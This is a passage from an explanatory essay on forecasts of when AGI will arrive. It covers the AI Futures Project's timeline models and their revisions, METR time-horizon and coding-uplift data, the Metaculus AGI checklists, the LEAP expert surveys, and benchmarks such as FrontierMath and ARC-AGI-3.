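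Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025, partly in response to another critic. This moved his median date for superhuman coders from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other. Most of the change came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. Under the revised models, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 was still roughly 25% to 40%.

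The critique is strongest against the precision of the dates, because the choice of curve changed the forecast by years and the data couldn't determine which curve was right. A model can still be useful without strong support for every part.

### The successor model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both models with one that covers the whole path to superintelligence. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The second stage automates research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until AI matches the best human researcher. AI then improves itself with little need for human researchers. The group counts AGI as reached during this process, when an AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

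With Lifland's median settings, the new model puts the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old time-horizon model. The group attributes the change to four causes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| A limit on research from the computing power needed for experiments | 1 year |
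| Revised settings, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from modeling research differently. For example, in the old model, doubling the speed of research permanently doubled the speed of progress, while in the new one each further improvement is harder to find.

The new model still has the main weakness titotal found. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it. Changing only the one that controls how much easier or harder each doubling gets can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found a smaller but still large effect with his own settings, where assuming steady exponential growth delayed his date by five years, to 2034. METR's alternative has eight parameters and reaches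 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

Lifland again added time for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages, moving his automated-coder date from late 2030 to mid-2032. Kokotajlo intuitively expected an earlier date than the model gave, but he kept the model's median and widened the range around it.

### From three years to one

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved up their forecasts for an automated coder, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

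To see roughly how much each change can matter, suppose the best AI starts with an 80% time horizon of one hour and the doubling time stays constant.

| Settings | Doublings needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year requirement, doubling every 5.5 months | 12.6 | 69 months |
| Three-year requirement, doubling every 4 months | 12.6 | 50 months |
| One-year requirement, doubling every 4 months | 11.0 | 44 months |

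The lower requirement brings the date forward by 6 months, and the faster doubling brings it forward by 19. Both effects are smaller in the actual model, where doublings get easier as horizons lengthen. The lower requirement therefore probably explains only a minor part of Kokotajlo's shift of about a year and a half. A larger change in the requirement would matter more, since at the same pace a requirement of 30 years would take 20 months longer to reach than a requirement of one year.

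Kokotajlo lowered the requirement to one year after seeing how well a new AI system performed, not because a measurement showed that one year was enough. His direct impression of progress therefore influenced one part of his decomposed forecast. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project suggested that, apart from the settings, the largest remaining difference between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates was intuition. To Kokotajlo, progress in coding agents seems to point to 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland expects it to take longer.

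### Time horizons beyond the test

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time for time horizons of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. The table shows 50% time horizons, which are longer than the 80% horizons used in the models. The last two horizons in the table come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

| AI system | 50% time horizon |
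|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (evaluated March 2026) | at least 16 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, so the older figures aren't exactly comparable with the newer ones. The horizon still grew much faster than METR's earlier trend of doubling every seven months, which would have taken it from one hour to a little over three in the year to February 2026.

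Progress has sped up, but doubling times may not keep shrinking. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027. AI companies have been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts. They can't keep increasing it this quickly once it takes up a large share of their total computing power. Kokotajlo made a similar argument in December 2025.

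METR may not be able to measure further progress. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, but the forecasts depend on horizons of a year or more. Longer tasks cost much more to build and test because someone has to be paid to spend weeks on each one.

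### Measuring the speed-up directly

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates from AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1.

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32 would delay that date by less than four months, while lowering the estimate of present uplift to 1.2 would delay it by almost a year.

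The present value is therefore a larger source of uncertainty than the threshold, and the evidence on it conflicts. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's surveys of its own staff gave 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, but the first figure was a median among heavy users and the second a geometric mean, so they are not directly comparable. Employees may also overestimate how much their company's product helps them.

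Kokotajlo also drew on a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the uplift for AI research labour as a whole at 1.7. The uplift for coding alone would presumably be higher. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results on research taste from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks whose answers can be checked. Those results don't show how well it would choose experiments when the choice is hard to check.

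Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a reason to expect the speed-up to grow. Its author had expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, but changed that view partly because AI did well on very large software tasks with easily checked results. As AI becomes more useful in AI research, it also speeds up later progress.

All three methods in the August update gave similar dates for the automated coder, and the overall forecasts moved slightly earlier. The agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the settings for each method, and the methods share assumptions about future computing power. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views, and that Lifland saw the results of the simplified uplift model before choosing his uplift settings.

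The update also clarified that the dates now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Someone who expects such intervention would need a later date. FutureSearch's date of 2033 already allowed for government intervention.

### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* made month-by-month predictions, so its authors can compare the early ones with what has happened. In April 2026, they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August their estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They calculated that if the pace held at 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

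They judged the section on coding automation in early 2026 very accurate and the one on mid-2026 more of a miss. China didn't appear to have merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and Anthropic and OpenAI were less secure than the scenario's fictional leading company. The largest error was about public attention. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase in AI's importance to the public, although they suspect the survey was a poor measure.

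This record is better than critics of the models might have expected, but the authors graded their own predictions and dropped some older ones from the August evaluation. Success so far mainly supports their view of how coding agents would improve. The scenario's fastest progress comes after AI automates coding, so the hardest part of the forecast remains untested.

### Gaps that nobody listed

The main reason to think these models predict general AI too early is that their lists of what must happen first may be incomplete. *Comments on AI 2027* argues that forecasters are poor at judging which abilities a job requires, and keep finding new gaps after AI closes the old ones. A reply there says that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from AGI, but concedes that people once thought playing chess well would require general intelligence.

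Lifland's "anything else" gap covers difficulties he didn't list, but his median for it is 5.5 months, only 13% of his total. If the unlisted gaps took as long as all the listed ones, his total would be about 74 months, almost the same as FutureSearch's. FutureSearch suggested coordination as a missing difficulty, since a team of AI agents has to decide which approach to try, who does each part and how to combine the results. The August update adds that AI's technical skill may improve faster than its judgment and alignment, in which case companies would have to keep people checking its work.

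The group's corrections give this objection some support. Most of the structural mistakes it found in 2025 had made its dates too early, including the bug, the treatment of diminishing returns and the failure to include experiments as a limit. Lifland had moved his overall forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes, and now thinks he was right to do so. Since then, time horizons and coding agents have improved faster than the group expected, which points to earlier dates.

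If a forecast has missed a gap, AI would complete ever longer test tasks without speeding up real projects to match. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the best 50% time horizon grew about twelvefold, while estimates of how much AI speeds up coding still range from almost nothing to fourfold. If better studies put the speedup near the bottom of that range, extending the time-horizon trend would give too early a date.

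## Dates for a checklist of abilities

*AI 2027* estimates how long AI would take to close each gap on its list. Other forecasters define general AI by a list of conditions but give only one date, for when a single system will meet them all. Their forecast is direct, even though its target has prerequisites, and the date depends on whichever prerequisite is met last.

### Two checklists on Metaculus

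Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, runs the two best-known questions of this kind. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) has an easier list than Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). Both lists include a Turing test, in which judges talk to a person and a program and try to tell which is which.

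| | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Written test | Score 90% on sentences that take common sense to interpret | Average 90% on a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, with at least 75% in each |
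| Problem solving | Match the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with one answer each |
| Action | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

A single system must do everything on the list and be integrated enough to, for example, explain its exam answers or describe its progress as it builds the car, so four specialised programs bundled together wouldn't qualify. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a betting market on the harder question, can be settled by a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a vote by the question's author and two AI experts.

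Metaculus originally used the easier list to define AGI, in *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, and later renamed the target "weakly general AI". The early version also required the system's training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams. Metaculus dropped this rule, which would be very hard to check for a model trained on much of the internet.

A system could meet the harder list without meeting the easier one, because only the easier one includes the Atari game. Either list could therefore be met first, although forecasters put the two dates about four years apart.

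### A date that moves away

The table shows how the median dates on Metaculus have changed.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

At one point, the median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. One trader in Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it, citing the video game Montezuma's Revenge and the rule that a single system must pass every test.

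The median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved 16 months later between late August 2025 and late July 2026. The passage of time explains the whole shift, so it isn't evidence that forecasters grew more pessimistic during a year of rapid progress. In August 2025, they gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by early January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. Straight lines between those points put about 36% of the probability before late July 2026. When that date passed without a weakly general AI, only the other 64% remained. The median of that remainder was mid-2029, which is more than 16 months after April 2027.

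The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, almost a year earlier than the forecasters' own curve from August 2025 implied. The range was still wide. In June 2026, the middle half of the probability on Metaculus ran from November 2026 to March 2032 for weakly general AI, and from March 2029 to June 2041 for the first general AI.

### One old video game

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thinks AI has already passed three of the four tests for weakly general AI. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with the common-sense test, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test. The remaining test is the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A single newer model could probably pass the other three.

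The Turing test is the most doubtful of the three. A 2023 forum post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, argued that this test was the hardest item on the list because judges who find a weakness can keep pressing on it. In the prize's final, each of four judges questioned every program for 25 minutes while also talking to a person, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The organisers last used this format in 2018 and have since ended the competition, so Metaculus would have to decide whether another test was close enough.

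The test can also penalise ability. A program that gives the exact population of Norway reveals that it is a machine, because most people couldn't do so. Developers could train a system to withhold such answers, but this would make it less useful to customers.

Montezuma's Revenge is hard for another reason. A player has to make many precise jumps before earning any points, so there is little feedback to learn from. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o four recent frames at a time and had it choose each move. GPT-4o scored 0, while people score 4,753. It correctly identified a key as its target but mistimed the movements needed to reach it. Sasso and colleagues call this the "knowing-doing gap".

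Models released after GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, still had trouble with similar games. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 Atari games, pausing the action while each model chose its moves. Programs trained for a single game ranked first in 14 of the 16 games where such programs were available. The general models often misjudged which way objects were moving, and some got stuck repeating the same moves whatever happened on the screen.

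These results don't show how far AI is from passing the Metaculus test. Fu and colleagues avoided games with sparse feedback, and Montezuma's Revenge isn't among the 20 they tested. Each run lasted 30 seconds, while the Metaculus question allows 100 hours of practice. AI companies have also since released stronger models than the ones in the study.

If Mollick is right about the other three tests, the forecast for weakly general AI now depends only on when an AI passes the fourth, which is playing an old video game. Companies have little commercial reason to train a general model to play it, and the question can't resolve until someone does so and announces the result. The median of August 2028 may therefore reflect when forecasters expect someone to try more than how general they expect AI to be by then.

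### The model car

The robot requirement seems the most likely to delay the first general AI. The exam is probably no longer an obstacle, since GPT-4o averaged 88.7% on it in 2024, just short of the required 90%. The two-hour Turing test could also come last, as it is longer than the Loebner final and lets judges use images and sound. Metaculus's median date doesn't show which item its forecasters expect to come last.

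The programming test may have a different flaw. If errors in the test cause correct answers to fail on more than a tenth of its problems, no system can score 90% without cheating. Errors can be this common. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes an update to the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. A flawed test on a checklist could delay the date indefinitely, however capable AI becomes.

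The list also fits the ordinary idea of AGI badly, because its conditions may be neither necessary nor sufficient. An AI that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot would not qualify. A system might also pass all four tests without being able to learn anything new, a possibility raised in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* Traders there put the chance that the list is too weak at 76%, though only seven people took part.

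Different groups can give very different dates for similar lists. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for a list of four tests that also included a two-hour adversarial Turing test and a broad exam. Three years later, Metaculus forecasters gave July 2032 for theirs. Differences between the lists probably explain little of the 28-year gap. The forecasters were different people, and the Metaculus group had seen ChatGPT and its successors.

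### AGI by majority vote

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses a much more demanding definition. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it as a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. For the survey of April and May 2026, it defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms the 90th-percentile human professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025.
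- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

This definition does not require robots, and its price limit is generous. Based on the $25 an hour that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for human-level work, the limit would be $125 an hour. By their cost estimates, the higher limit would have raised their probability of cheap enough AI from 16% to about 25%.

The word "every" makes this requirement strict. An AI that outdid nearly all programmers, lawyers and accountants would still fail if there were one desk job it couldn't do well. The date therefore depends on the occupation that takes AI the longest to master, as with full automation of labor in the AI Impacts surveys.

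The question is when more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be well after the system first appears. Someone would have to compare AI with good professionals in hundreds of occupations, and the panelists would have to accept the results. They could also agree too early, if a system impressed them before anyone had tested it in the less familiar jobs.

In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters both give a median 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

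The year 2050 is the median date if AGI arrives this century. The overall probability that AGI arrives by a given year this century is the conditional probability for that year multiplied by 80%, the probability that it arrives this century at all.

| Year | Experts' probability, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
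| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% in 2057 or 2058, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. This is approximate, because it combines the median answers to two questions instead of each person's pair of answers. Still, comparing LEAP's 2050 with an unconditional median from another survey makes the experts look seven or eight years more optimistic than they are.

The conditions above come from the institute's main text, but a footnote describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best person is much harder than beating the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks is a looser requirement than 90% of them in every occupation. A reader who saw only the footnote would think the date referred to a different event.

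Answers to another question in the survey suggest that the AGI definition is demanding. The question used Nate Silver's scale for rating technologies by their effect on society, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, compared with roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, many of the experts seem to think AI could matter as much as agriculture before the panel agrees that it is AGI.

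### A share of votes reported as a probability

An earlier LEAP report led to a dispute about what its numbers meant. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

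The survey asked panelists what share of a future panel would choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. This differs from asking for each scenario's probability.

A scenario can be the best match without coming true. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, the slow scenario would still be the closest of the three, so the 28% includes every outcome in which AI progresses less than that scenario describes.

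A share of votes isn't a probability either. Suppose a panelist is certain that 2030 will look moderate to most people and rapid to a quarter of them. That panelist should answer 25% for the rapid scenario, despite giving it no chance of winning the vote.

Critics, including titotal, raised these problems with the institute, which revised its report. The question had also confused participants. One forecaster who answered it later admitted to describing it wrongly.

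A third criticism, harder to settle, was that even the slow scenario was too ambitious. In it, AI does many of the tasks of a research assistant or travel agent, and household robots make coffee in some modern homes. One critic put the probability of such progress by 2030 well below 0.1%, and suspected that starting from such an ambitious scenario had pulled panelists' answers upwards. A defender replied that panelists had given the slow scenario only 28%, so most of them can't have found it wildly optimistic. The critic answered that defenders could have cited a high figure too, as evidence that panelists had seen past the wording. The critic is right that these answers alone can't rule out a framing effect. To measure one, the institute would have to give some panelists a less ambitious slow scenario.

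Each scenario lists many abilities, as the Metaculus questions do, but panelists choose the scenario that fits best, so progress on one ability can make up for a lack of progress on another. If AI cured several cancers but never wrote a good novel, most panelists might still call progress rapid, while a checklist that included the novel would count as unmet.

Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* takes the stricter approach in principle. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean commentary, reports that Benaich grades a prediction with several conditions on all of them rather than on the easiest. But the last prediction in his October 2026 edition is "AGI 2027", with no definition. That date is 23 years earlier than the LEAP experts' conditional median, and without a definition nobody can tell how much of the gap is disagreement about AI.

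### Scoring ten abilities

A checklist normally gives no credit for partial success. Dan Hendrycks, who helped create both the exam and the programming test in Metaculus's harder list, has proposed a definition that gives partial credit. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which he wrote with Song and other colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a psychological theory of human intelligence to divide this into ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision and speed, and gives each one up to ten points.

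GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The models came out 29 months apart, so the score rose by about one percentage point a month. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 100% in early 2029.

That date would be misleading, because the total score doesn't show which ability is furthest behind. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics but, like GPT-4, scored zero for storing long-term memories, so extending the trend for that ability gives no date. An AI could score 90% and still forget everything it learned at work as soon as a conversation ended. Reaching 100% requires full marks on all ten abilities, so the date is again the latest of the ten individual dates.

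Weighting the ten areas equally is also a choice, and a person who couldn't form new memories would struggle to hold almost any job, however well they did in the other nine. The score is useful for showing where AI's abilities are uneven, but the definition doesn't include a forecast, and the total is a poor basis for one.

Memory also appears on lists made by two prominent sceptics of short timelines. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in Dwarkesh Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that AI systems can't keep learning from what people tell them and that they use computers poorly, among other shortcomings. He expected these problems to take about ten years to work through.

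Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He thinks they lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and he has estimated that human-level AI is at least a decade away.

Neither Karpathy nor LeCun derives his date from his list. Karpathy doesn't estimate how long it will take to give AI lasting memory, or whether people will solve that problem alongside the others or after them. Both men expect a long wait because of the problems they list, but "a decade" is a direct judgment. Someone who agreed with every item could still expect AGI in three years if they thought one new method would solve all the problems.

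### Hard tests that fell quickly

Recent AI progress gives some reason to doubt long estimates for missing abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that as a LEAP panelist in 2025 he predicted AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

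Todd gives one reason for this mistake that could affect any checklist that uses percentages. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score starts at 2% and doubles every four months. It gains two points in the first four months, and a forecaster who expects the same gain every four months will predict 12% at twenty months, when continued doubling would bring it to 64%. Growth has to slow as the score nears 100%, but by then the forecaster's predicted dates will already be years too late.

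AI scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games that come without instructions. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the set in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. Less than six months later, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported a score of 62.7%.

Critics reply that an AI can pass a test without having the ability people had in mind. Chess programs, for example, won by searching huge numbers of moves, without any general intelligence. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term "AGI" became popular partly in reaction to such narrow successes. Researchers wanted a name for the broader goal that the chess computer Deep Blue had not addressed.

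This reply works better for some abilities than others, and it seems weak for mathematics. Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas, and he now thinks he was wrong. In September 2026, an AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, although checking the proof could take several years. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 didn't expect AI to solve a problem of that kind until about 2054.

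The reply is much stronger for tasks that require acting in real time. Models that could do advanced mathematics still misjudged moving objects in the Atari games that Fu and colleagues used. A forecaster who took high mathematics scores as a sign that AI was close to passing every item on Metaculus's lists would have been too optimistic about the game.

The two kinds of target also attract different amounts of effort. AI companies compete on well-known benchmarks such as FrontierMath and may train their models specifically for them, so scores can rise before the broader ability does, and the date for such a benchmark can be too early as a guide to general AI. Few companies care about Montezuma's Revenge or a model Ferrari, so an AI might be able to do either task for years before anyone demonstrates it, which would make the date too late.

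Even a clear pass can depend on the tools that the testers allow. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in a standard setup that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as it works. Someone who counts those features as part of the system could say that AI has mastered these games, while someone waiting for a model with a lasting memory of its own could call the features a workaround and leave lasting memory on the list.
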